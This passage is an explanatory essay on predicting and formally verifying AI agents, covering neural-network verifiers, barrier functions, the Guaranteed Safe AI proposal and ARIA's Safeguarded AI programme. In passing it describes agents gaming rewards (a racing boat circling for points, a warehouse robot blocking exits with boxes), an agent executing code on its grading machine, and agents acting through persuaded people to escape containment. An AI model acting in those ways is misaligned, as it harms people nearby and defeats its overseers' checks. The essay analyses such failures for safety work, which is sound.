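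OpenAI's boat is an example of the same mistake. If the agent's goal had been to finish the race, it would have been reasonable to predict that a capable agent would finish. Knowing the reward would have led to a better prediction, but that isn't always enough, because an agent can learn a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. The prediction also depends on the agent being competent in the situation it meets. People have beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into unusual positions.

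People can try to infer an agent's goal from its past results. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a thermostat. Nobody can predict when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the temperature stays at 20 degrees. A result that stays the same while the actions vary is good evidence that the system is steering towards it, but weaker evidence about what the system would do in a different environment. For example, if all the targets in CoastRunners had been on the racing line, an agent collecting points and an agent trying to finish might have looked the same.

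Some predictions need less knowledge of an agent's goal. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power was for, since energy is useful for many purposes. Such reasoning lets us predict some of the means an agent might use, but not which result it will reach.

Even a correct prediction of the result covers only what the goal includes. The warehouse robot's makers could confidently predict that the box would arrive, and would be right whether the robot used the main aisle or went through a crowded canteen.

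### Predicting what an agent cannot do

People can try to establish what an agent is unable to do instead of predicting what it will do. Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do there. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board, since the novice can't imagine everything it might play, but containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock over the board.

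The novice can predict that the program won't upset the board without knowing its strategy or even its goal, because its only output is the name of a move. A chess program trained to lose, or to annoy its opponent, would be just as unable to upset the board. But this reasoning depends on what the program is connected to, and it no longer applies if someone installs the same program in a robot that moves the pieces.

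Such a bound can also fail because the agent has a way of acting that nobody counted. Yudkowsky imagines a noughts-and-crosses program that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. This is fanciful, but the article on rich domains describes a real evolutionary search that was meant to produce a clock circuit and made a radio out of transistors. That search could change the circuit itself, whereas training a game-playing network normally changes only its parameters, so it is a weak precedent for ordinary software. A more realistic example is the *Incident-Arena* agent that could run its own code on the grading machine. An agent may also be able to act through people, for example by persuading an employee to make a payment from a bank account it can't access.

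Other bounds fail because people lack a relevant fact. Yudkowsky asks what someone in the eleventh century would make of a sketch of an air conditioner. They might understand cooling a house with river water, but they wouldn't see that the machine would work, because they wouldn't know the physics behind it. He calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can succeed in ways that people wouldn't recognise as solutions even if they saw them in advance. Listing such an agent's possible actions would not help much, because people could examine the dangerous one and think it harmless.

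How much to trust a bound therefore depends on how well people understand the part of the world it relies on. Chemistry is well understood, and Yampolskiy quotes an argument from Arbital that even a very intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. Human psychology is complicated, and people have often been surprised by new ways of influencing them, so a claim that an agent cannot talk its operators into something deserves much less confidence than a claim that it cannot make gold.

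Vinge's principle alone doesn't support Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. The novice can't predict the chess program's moves, but none of the moves it can make will hurt anyone. To show that an agent is unsafe, one has to show that some action it can take would do harm, and unpredictability doesn't establish that.

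## Proving that a policy never takes a forbidden action

Running a copy of a policy tests one input at a time, whereas formal verification can cover a whole set. If engineers can prove that no sensor reading in a set makes the factory controller open a certain valve, they don't need to know which of those readings will occur. The proof covers them all, including any that occur while the controller is following a strategy nobody foresaw.

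Such a proof does not rule out novel strategies. Suppose engineers prove that the warehouse robot never drives forward when its sensors report something less than half a metre ahead. The guarantee holds in the canteen as well as in the main aisle, provided the readings there belong to the set the proof covers. But the robot can still discover the shortcut through the canteen, since each step of that route may be allowed.

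### Stating the problem

Engineers first have to specify exactly what they want to prove. They need the policy f, which here is a trained neural network, a set X of inputs, and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The policy is unsafe on X if

f(x) ∈ Y for some x ∈ X

where ∈ means "is in". An input that meets this condition is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the policy on it.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) sorts verification methods into three families. Single-step methods check one decision but not what happens afterwards. Multi-step methods track the agent and its surroundings over a whole run. Enumeration methods identify all the inputs on which a policy fails.

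Their single-step example is a robot that steers with a laser distance sensor. Its policy scores three actions (forward, left and right), and the robot takes the one with the highest score. To prove that the robot won't drive into an obstacle directly ahead, engineers define X as all readings close to those that such an obstacle would normally produce, to allow for sensor noise. They define Y as all outputs in which "forward" has the highest score.

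One approach is to search X for a counterexample. To prove that there is none, a program called a verifier can compute a set R that contains every output the policy can produce from X. Finding exactly those outputs is usually too slow, so R also contains some that the policy never produces, and researchers call it an over-approximation. The policy is safe on X if R and Y have nothing in common:

R ∩ Y = ∅

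If R and Y partly overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only outputs that the policy never produces. If R lies entirely inside Y, every input in X leads to a forbidden output. The survey's formal definition for this approach counts only this last case as a violation, so it would not count a policy that fails on half its inputs. A safety proof needs the stricter condition that R and Y don't overlap.

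### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest way to compute R is to replace each number in the network with a range. Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Here is a policy small enough to check by hand:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x)

Suppose x is a sensor reading and a positive y makes the agent accelerate, which its makers have forbidden for these readings.

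Let x lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Then 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so ReLU(2x − 1) lies between 0 and 0.2, while ReLU(x) lies between 0.4 and 0.6. y is at most the largest first term minus the smallest second term, or 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. This is below 0, so the agent does not accelerate on any of the infinitely many readings in this range.

On the wider range from 0.2 to 0.8, y never rises above −0.2, but the same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which proves nothing. The bound is too high because it combines values that can't occur together. The first term reaches 0.6 only when x is 0.8, and the second falls to 0.2 only when x is 0.2.

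The remedy is to split the range and try again on each piece:

| Inputs x | ReLU(2x − 1) | ReLU(x) | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 | inconclusive |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 to 0.5 | −0.2 | safe |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.1 | inconclusive |
| 0.5 to 0.65 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.65 | −0.2 | safe |
| 0.65 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.65 to 0.8 | −0.05 | safe |

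The three safe pieces cover everything from 0.2 to 0.8, so the proof is complete. In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier computes a bound for each piece, sets aside the pieces that pass, and splits the rest. Splitting can't prove an unsafe policy safe. If the range went up to 1.1, y would be 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1 at that reading, so the agent would accelerate, and the verifier should report the reading as a counterexample.

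A better bound can make splitting unnecessary. Plain intervals lose track of the fact that both terms depend on the same x, so verifiers often use straight lines in x as bounds instead. When 2x − 1 lies between −0.6 and 0.6, ReLU(2x − 1) is never more than x − 0.2. Since x is positive, ReLU(x) is just x. Therefore

y ≤ (x − 0.2) − x = −0.2

which settles the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8 in one go. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best verifiers in this annual contest combine linear bounds of this kind with branch and bound, and run them on graphics processors.

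### Why the cost can grow exponentially

Each split turns one piece into two, so if no piece passes early, k rounds of splitting leave 2ᵏ pieces. More inputs mean more ranges to split. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, and doing so ten times gives 2⁵⁰, about a million billion. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers, and halving each range once would give a number of pieces with 925 digits.

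Verifiers often divide the problem into cases by what the network's neurons do, instead of by ranges of inputs. A ReLU neuron either outputs 0 or passes its input through unchanged. Once the verifier fixes which of these each neuron does, the remaining calculation is linear and easy. But a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly 10⁹⁰. Verification is practical only because a good bound on the network's output lets the verifier rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

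Single-step verification is NP-hard, which roughly means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

One set of test cases in the competition consists of logic puzzles rewritten as small ReLU networks. Each puzzle has up to 100 true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each containing three conditions, at least one of which must hold. The network has a counterexample only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

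NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many useful cases are much easier. Four of the verifiers settled all 100 puzzles correctly. In another test, the leading verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries about image classifiers and left 2,994 undecided. A timeout is not evidence that the classifier is safe or unsafe.

### What verifiers can do now

The standard test for verifiers is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It has 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation and outputs a score for each of five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Researchers have written ten properties that the advice should satisfy. Verifiers check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries.

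Early attempts at these queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 contest, three verifiers settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. Counterexamples are also useful because they show engineers specific situations in which the advice breaks the rule.

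These proofs depend on the verifier being correct, and verifiers have bugs. In the main part of the contest, the organisers recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed verifier that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. A false proof could let a dangerous policy through, which is more serious than the time an engineer loses to a false alarm. The organisers eventually want to require every claim of safety to come with a proof that a separate program can check, much as Lean checks mathematics. That would also reduce the need to trust the verifier's developers. Researchers had an AI coding tool write the runner-up, vibecheck, in a two-month project, and the organisers recorded no errors for it.

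A subtler problem is that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and two programs running the same network can round differently. The contest organisers had to use a single version of the software for checking counterexamples, because borderline ones can be valid in one version and invalid in another. An upper bound of −0.2 leaves plenty of room for rounding errors, but a bound of −0.0000001 might not.

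### Proofs about whole runs

A policy can pass a check on every decision and still end in disaster, because small errors add up or a series of permitted moves leads to a situation with no safe action left. To prove safety over many steps, engineers specify a set of starting situations and a set of unsafe ones, then try to show that no run from any start reaches an unsafe one. The proof relies on a world model, a description of how each action changes the agent's surroundings, but doesn't show that this description is accurate.

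The obvious method is to compute the range of possible states after one step and use it as the input for the next, but the ranges can become too wide to prove that the policy is safe. Suppose a cart is between 1 and 2 metres from a wall, and its policy is to move forward by half the remaining distance. It will never reach the wall. But plain intervals treat the distance (1 to 2 metres) and the move (0.5 to 1 metre) as independent, so they give a new distance of 0 to 1.5 metres, when the true range is 0.5 to 1. After a second step, they give a range of −0.75 to 1.5 metres, which includes positions inside the wall. Linear bounds would handle this cart easily, but Marzari and colleagues note in their survey that the over-approximation also grows with the number of steps in methods based on linear bounds.

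Another approach avoids following the run at all. Engineers look for a function h, which assigns a number to each situation and has three properties:

1. h is positive in every starting situation.
2. h is zero or negative in every unsafe situation.
3. If h is positive before a step, it is still positive afterwards.

Together these guarantee that the agent never reaches an unsafe situation, however long it runs. For the cart, h can be the distance to the wall, because half of a positive distance is still positive. Control engineers call such a function a barrier function, and they use a related type, the Lyapunov function, to show that a system settles into a desired state.

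The third property concerns one step, so a single-step verifier can check it, even when both h and the policy are neural networks. Ladner and colleagues include 80 queries of this general kind about a controller for a simplified flying drone. Two verifiers settled all of them, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. A small network trained to imitate the drone's physics served as the world model, and the system had only six inputs. For larger systems, finding a suitable h is itself difficult. If engineers train a network to find it, they still have to verify what the network learned.

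Some requirements also cover what happens over time, such as visiting every shelf on a list and never entering the canteen. Engineers can write these in temporal logic, a formal language with terms like "always" and "eventually". They turn the requirement into a simple machine that tracks how much of the requirement a run has met so far, and the verifier has to check every combination of situation and machine state. If the robot may visit 20 shelves in any order, the machine needs more than a million states, one for each possible set of shelves already visited.

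The survey defines a cooperating team of agents as unsafe if at least one of them can break the rule, so engineers can check each agent separately. But two warehouse robots could each correctly enter a crossing that looks empty and then collide. The survey leaves open when separate proofs are enough to make the whole team safe.

### Mapping where a policy fails

A counterexample shows that a policy can break a rule, but not on what share of its inputs. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proposed counting the inputs that break the rule. Their procedure runs an ordinary verifier twice on each piece of the input set, first to look for an input that breaks the rule and then for one that keeps it. If no input breaks the rule, the piece is safe, and if none keeps it, the piece is unsafe. If there are inputs of both kinds, the procedure halves the piece and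 checks each half the same way. On a tiny network that takes two numbers, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs broke the rule, or 87.7 percent.

Marzari and colleagues suggest reading this percentage as the probability of an unsafe action. That is right only if every input is equally likely. An agent's actions affect which situations it meets, so it might avoid a large unsafe region or go straight into a tiny one.

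Counting is also harder than finding a single counterexample. The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Finding one solution to a logic puzzle, for example, proves that a solution exists but doesn't show how many there are.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, compared an exact method with their own probabilistic one, RF-ProVe. Both mapped the inputs for which the networks in VCAS, another aircraft collision-avoidance system, choose one particular advisory out of nine. These inputs would form the unsafe region if that advisory were forbidden. The exact method took 6,352 seconds on average, about an hour and three-quarters, while RF-ProVe took 0.3 seconds. RF-ProVe returned 15 boxes that covered 90.5 percent of the region,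 and 0.06 percent of the boxes' volume lay outside it.

RF-ProVe samples inputs, uses them to propose boxes, and then tests each box with random points. Suppose less than 99.5 percent of a box belongs to the region. The chance that n random points in the box all belong to it is then less than

0.995ⁿ

which falls below one in a thousand when n is 1,379. The program rejects any box in which a test point falls outside the region. This gives 99.9 percent confidence for a single box, but a program that tested a thousand bad boxes might still accept one of them.

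The missing 9.5 percent of the region is a serious gap if the boxes mark dangerous inputs and engineers treat everything else as safe. If the boxes instead mark safe inputs and engineers treat everything else as dangerous, the gap only makes the agent more cautious than necessary, but the 0.06 percent error becomes dangerous.

On VCAS, engineers could avoid that error with little computing time by using PREMAP, a method whose boxes never include a wrong input. It covered 90.8 percent of the region in 12.8 seconds. The case for accepting some error is stronger on harder problems. On an aerospace control task called Dubins rejoin, Marzari and colleagues found that PREMAP covered only 78.7 percent of the region in 656 seconds, whereas RF-ProVe covered 90 percent in 66 seconds. The exact method couldn't handle a network of that size.

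### Language-model agents

None of this comes close to a proof about a large language-model agent. One obstacle is that these models are transformers, whose attention layers work out how much each word should affect the others by multiplying pairs of numbers, both of which depend on the input. The results are much harder to bound than those of an ordinary layer, which multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights.

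Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, explain why it is hard to bound the product of two variables accurately with a linear function. If q and k each lie between −1 and 1, one valid upper bound on their product is q − k + 1. It is exact when both are 1, but when q is 1 and k is −1, it gives 3 although the product is −1. Another bound, k − q + 1, is exact at that point but equally loose when q is −1 and k is 1. Taking the lower of the two bounds would be more accurate, but the verifier would then have two cases for every product, and the combinations would multiply from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues instead blend the two into a single linear bound and adjust the blend for each product.

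They tested this on classifiers with up to six layers that label reviews as positive or negative, changing the numbers that represent one word in each review. For the six-layer models, their method proved that the label would stay the same under changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could handle. However, the average time for the six-layer model on one set of reviews rose from 11 seconds to 973.

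The 2026 competition included two image-classifying transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Verifiers tried to prove that changes of one brightness level, out of 255, anywhere in an image would not alter the classifier's answer. The overall winner proved this for 123 of 200 images. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this is weak evidence of a breakthrough because, as Ladner and colleagues note, the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so false proofs might go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten bad results on other tests. The winner settled all 18 queries about an older type of image network with 138 million parameters, so size alone is not the obstacle. However, some of those queries allowed changes to only a single pixel, which leaves far fewer possible inputs to check.

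An agent's memory makes the input set larger. A language model's next action depends on everything in its context, which may include the user's request, web pages and the results of earlier actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible histories just 1,000 pieces long. A proof doesn't have to list them, but it needs a compact description of the ones that can occur. Marzari and colleagues' survey describes a similar problem for older networks with an internal memory. A verifier that allows too many memory states will report failures from states that no real history could produce, and nobody has a practical way to exclude exactly those states.

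Recent work has made progress on narrower questions. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) examines a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, that turns the description of an engineering part into a sequence of operations. The method expands the model's possible outputs into a tree, with a probability on each branch, and computes the chance of reaching a given result. Because it leaves out some branches, it gives a range instead of a single number. If the branches it follows carry 97 percent of the probability, and those that end badly carry 1 percent, the chance of a bad ending is between 1 and 4 percent. Each range applies to only one input description, so these results fall far short of proving something about every request a user might type.

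*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a language model with a simpler machine that has a fixed number of states and is easier to analyse. Its formal guarantees cover only a restricted kind of transformer, and an approximation that is close overall may still miss a rare forbidden output. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses rare outputs directly. According to the paper, earlier work on certifying transformers mostly examined whether small changes to the input could change the answer, rather than how likely an unsafe output is.

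Even a perfect verifier would need a formal statement of what the agent must not do. This is easy for VCAS, because Y can be one of nine advisories. For a software agent, engineers could forbid a particular delete command, but an ordinary program can block it without any proof about the network. Nobody has precisely defined the set of all emails that would mislead a customer, and the same sentence may be honest in one conversation and deceptive in another.

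The set of inputs is just as hard to define. One group of queries in the competition concerns a filter that should recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. To define X, the designers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box containing the lists for all of them. Two verifiers settled every query about this filter and a similar one for medical questions, but the proofs cover only the small network's behaviour inside the box. Some points in the box may match no real sentence, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside it, where the proof doesn't apply.

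## What a proof assumes about the world and about harm

A barrier function can guarantee that the warehouse robot never hits a worker, however long it runs, but the guarantee depends on how the engineers described the brakes, the floor and the workers. If the floor is wetter than they assumed, the robot may slide into someone even though the proof contains no mistake. The proof also covers only the kind of harm the engineers chose to rule out, so a robot that never hits anyone may still do harm in another way.

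*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI write such assumptions down and derive safety from them. The proposal combines a world model, a *safety specification* that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier's guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure, and it depends on the world model being right. The world model must include every future effect that matters to the specification.

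They cite bridges as part of their case for this approach. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would give if it worked, so a high grade doesn't mean that anyone has built it:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
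|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification holds in all possible worlds |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated attacks that also use the system's internal states | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

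"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, where engineers at least know how much they have left unchecked. On the paper's scales, the ACAS Xu proofs have a level 9 verifier and level 3 rules. They have no world model, because they cover the system's advice and not what the aircraft does next.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who favours formal verification as one method among several, objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, is far too big for verification tools. He is right about the weights, but the proposal doesn't depend on analysing them. The verifier can check each output before it takes effect. The robot would submit a route with a proof that it is safe, and a small program would check the proof, much as Lean checks mathematical proofs, and accept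 or reject the route.

### The British programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this idea with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI, whose first director was Dalrymple. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to run powerful AI behind gatekeepers in areas such as energy networks, and so build agreement that it should act only through them.

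ARIA has since changed its plans. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped a competition for machine-learning research shortly before applications closed because the leading models had improved faster than he expected. Many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the competition's £18 million to tools for writing and checking world models, specifications and proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

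Nora Ammann, an author of the 2024 paper who now directs the programme, adds in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to the overview of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress has also disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. These reasons don't include a failure of the mathematics, but they support another of Hatfield-Dodds's criticisms. He argues that a plan to build only well-behaved tools is unstable, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and carrying out the answer. Similarly, a gatekeeper restrains only the agents whose owners install one.

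The new work partly avoids this problem, because its proofs concern the software that an agent might attack. Dalrymple's example is a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet. Such a firewall would resist anyone's agent, as long as the attack stayed within the proof's assumptions. Ammann reports that verified components from an earlier American programme withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

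The funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will then attack each system. These attacks make sense even after a proof, because they can expose a false assumption.

AI is also making proofs easier to produce, but Ammann points out that as machines do more of the proving, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit.

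### The case against trusting the world model

A bridge doesn't look for loads that its engineers forgot, but training may lead an agent to the equivalent. This suggests an argument that proofs will fail where people need them most:

1. Every world model leaves out some means by which the agent could act.
2. An agent selected for results gains from any omitted means that works.
3. The proof holds only inside the model.
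4. So the strategies most in need of checking are the likeliest to escape it.

Some omissions are hard to avoid in the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip until the electrical disturbance changes data in neighbouring rows, which the program has no permission to access. A proof about the software normally assumes that stored data stays the same until a program writes to it. The first premise is much weaker for an agent with few connections to the world, such as a program that can only output a chess move.

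A deliberately loose model can also cover behaviour that it doesn't describe in detail. Nobody can predict where a worker will walk, so engineers can let the workers in the model move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and require the proof to hold for every path. Computer scientists call this *nondeterminism*. The model gives a set of possibilities without saying how likely each one is. Suppose the robot drives at 1 metre per second and stops within half a second of sensing a worker. In that time, the gap between them can shrink by at most

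(1 + 2) × 0.5 = 1.5 metres

so a robot that brakes whenever a worker comes within 2 metres will be standing still before they touch. The proof holds even if the worker dances or walks backwards.

The limit of 2 metres per second is still an assumption. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery agent that finds a rarely used shortcut through a warehouse. The agent's world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that the agent has never met drive there. A forklift moving at 5 metres per second and the robot in the example above could close a gap of 3 metres in half a second, so braking at 2 metres would be too late. Engineers could loosen the model to allow for forklifts, but then the robot would have to brake more than 3 metres from anything that moves, and it might get stuck in a busy aisle. If the model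 allowed objects to move at any speed, the robot could meet the specification only by staying parked.

Allowing a wider range of speeds in the model doesn't account for a mechanism that the model omits, such as interference between memory rows. To cover every unknown effect, engineers would have to assume that any action might have any result, and then they could prove nothing useful. Nondeterminism therefore works best for effects that people know about but can't predict.

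The same trade-off arises in biology. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Supporters reply that a machine could accept only sequences on an approved list, or refuse any whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell. Neither check requires a simulation of the human body. But whoever compiles the list must still judge which sequences are safe, and the cell-entry rule would block some gene therapies and might let a toxin through. Dalrymple and colleagues list a machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens as one of the easier early projects. They also suggest an agent that would limit the risk from any given sequence, but Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies fully to that idea.

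Whether an agent gains from something the world model omits depends partly on where it learns. A robot can earn a reward from such a thing if it keeps learning in the real warehouse, but not if it trains entirely inside the model. An agent built on a language model has also learned about many things from text that the world model omits, and it may work out how to use them without further training. The omitted thing must also be useful for the task, and most of what a warehouse model leaves out, such as the colour of the walls, would not help the robot deliver boxes.

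Nobody disputes that the proof holds only inside the model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest taking the model's possible errors into account. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million, this guarantees 99.9 percent over 1,000 steps. But engineers might estimate ε from records of the main aisle. If the robot found a route where the model was wrong once in a thousand steps, the guarantee over the same distance would fall to 37 percent. The agent's choices affect how often the model is wrong, so the engineers need a value of ε that holds wherever the agent might go.

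Engineers can also look for errors while the agent runs. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a trustworthy backup system when the two don't match. Delgrange suggests that the verifier should mark routes as uncertified when the agent has too little experience of them, though his paper presents a research plan rather than a tested system. A monitor helps only if its sensors detect the error in time for the backup to act. Ammann also points out that people who didn't produce the proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them.

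The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong. A proof can cover novel strategies that only combine known means in an unexpected way, like the shortcut through the canteen, but not strategies that use something the model left out or got wrong. Nobody has measured what share of dangerous strategies are of this second kind, but more capable agents will probably find more of them because they can search more widely.

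Hatfield-Dodds makes the related practical objection that a world model only moves the problem, because developers then have to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time listing specific threats and asking whether each is a real concern. Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered this kind of argument in their paper, saying that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a real advantage, because outsiders can challenge a written assumption about braking distance, for example, but it doesn't help with assumptions that nobody has noticed.

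They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because a dangerous agent needs only one working plan, which it can correct as it goes along, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the agent might try.

### What undecidability rules out

Another objection, from the theory of computation, would apply even if the world model were perfect. In the early 1950s the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do.

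Suppose, for example, that a checker could always decide correctly whether a program will ever delete a customer's files. For any calculation P that can't delete files itself, we could write a program that runs P and then deletes the files. That program deletes files only if P finishes, so we could use the checker to decide whether any calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every calculation. If one could, somebody could write a program that looked up whether it was predicted to finish and then did the opposite.

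So no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. But people can still prove that particular programs are safe, and a checker can avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "not proved". The theorem also doesn't apply to a single decision by a network like those in the previous section, because the network does a fixed number of calculations and always finishes. Proofs about such a decision are limited by computing time. Undecidability matters more for an agent that writes and runs its own programs.

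Supporters of formal verification reply that they need only verify systems designed to be verifiable. For example, an engineer can ensure that a program will stop by building in a time limit. An agent that writes software can submit a proof with each program, and the gatekeeper can reject any program that lacks one. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating old code into another programming language, with a proof that the new version does the same thing and avoids specified security flaws.

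The reply is correct, but relying on it limits what people can build. A checker that always gives a verdict and never passes an unsafe program must reject some safe ones, because no checker can decide safety for every program. One of the rejected programs might be the best solution to the task. Engineers may also have to give up an agent that already works and build a different one. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicitly written software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. If that doubt is right, some valuable work would be left to agents without proofs. Ammann also acknowledges that the effort of proof has scaled poorly with the size of the system, and ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

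### A harm that the specification never named

The robot's specification so far, never to touch a person while moving, is simple, but rules for other agents can be much harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the recipient and what they do with it, so the rule would need a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

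Specifying what a whole system must do can be easier than specifying what each part must do. Nobody has an exact definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but engineers can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian. The robot's rule also describes what the whole system must do. Suppose the engineers have proved that the robot follows this rule, and that every assumption in the proof is true.

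The robot earns more reward for faster deliveries and loses time whenever it brakes for a worker. It can also set boxes down, because shelves are sometimes full. During training it learns that workers avoid an aisle with a box across the end, so it starts leaving boxes there and driving through the empty aisles at full speed. One evening a fire alarm goes off while one of the boxes is blocking an exit.

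The robot has not touched anyone, and the proof is still true. The world model was right about everything the proof used, since it already allowed workers to walk wherever they liked, but the specification didn't mention exits. The rule against collisions contributed to the harm, because it made the robot drive slowly near people. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this kind of failure as *Goodhart's law*, in which a measure that normally tracks what people want may stop doing so once an agent optimises for it. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for an agent that is good at planning.

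The engineers could add a rule that exits must stay clear, but the next box might block the first-aid cabinet. A broader rule that the robot may put boxes down only in marked bays would protect both, with no need to list them. Dalrymple and colleagues call such rules "conservative" because they are meant to be sufficient for safety but not necessary for it. The marked-bay rule would also stop the robot from putting down a box outside a bay to make way for a stretcher.

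Even the broader rule would not keep the exits clear. If the robot is passing a fire door when the alarm sounds, workers will hurry towards the door and come within 2 metres of the robot. The robot will then brake and stay still, as the proof guarantees, blocking the door for as long as anyone is that close. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" that ranks rules by priority, and a similar ranking could let the robot creep away from the door. But the engineers would first have to notice the conflict and decide how much risk of a low-speed collision to accept in return for a clear exit.

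Dalrymple and colleagues propose using AI systems to criticise draft specifications and to find cases where two drafts would give different results. Such a search might well find the blocked fire door before the robot started work, provided the model it searched included fires and doors.

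## Estimating rare failures from tests

The warehouse robot's makers could run it for a few thousand deliveries and count how often it blocks an exit, instead of proving that it never does. A trial in the real warehouse doesn't require a world model or a guess about the robot's strategy. But when failures are rare, a trial without any is much weaker evidence of safety than people tend to expect.

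Suppose the robot makes n deliveries and none of them fails. If every delivery has the same chance p of failing, whatever happened on the others, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The makers want to know how large p could still be. By convention, they rule out any value that would have given a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

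n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

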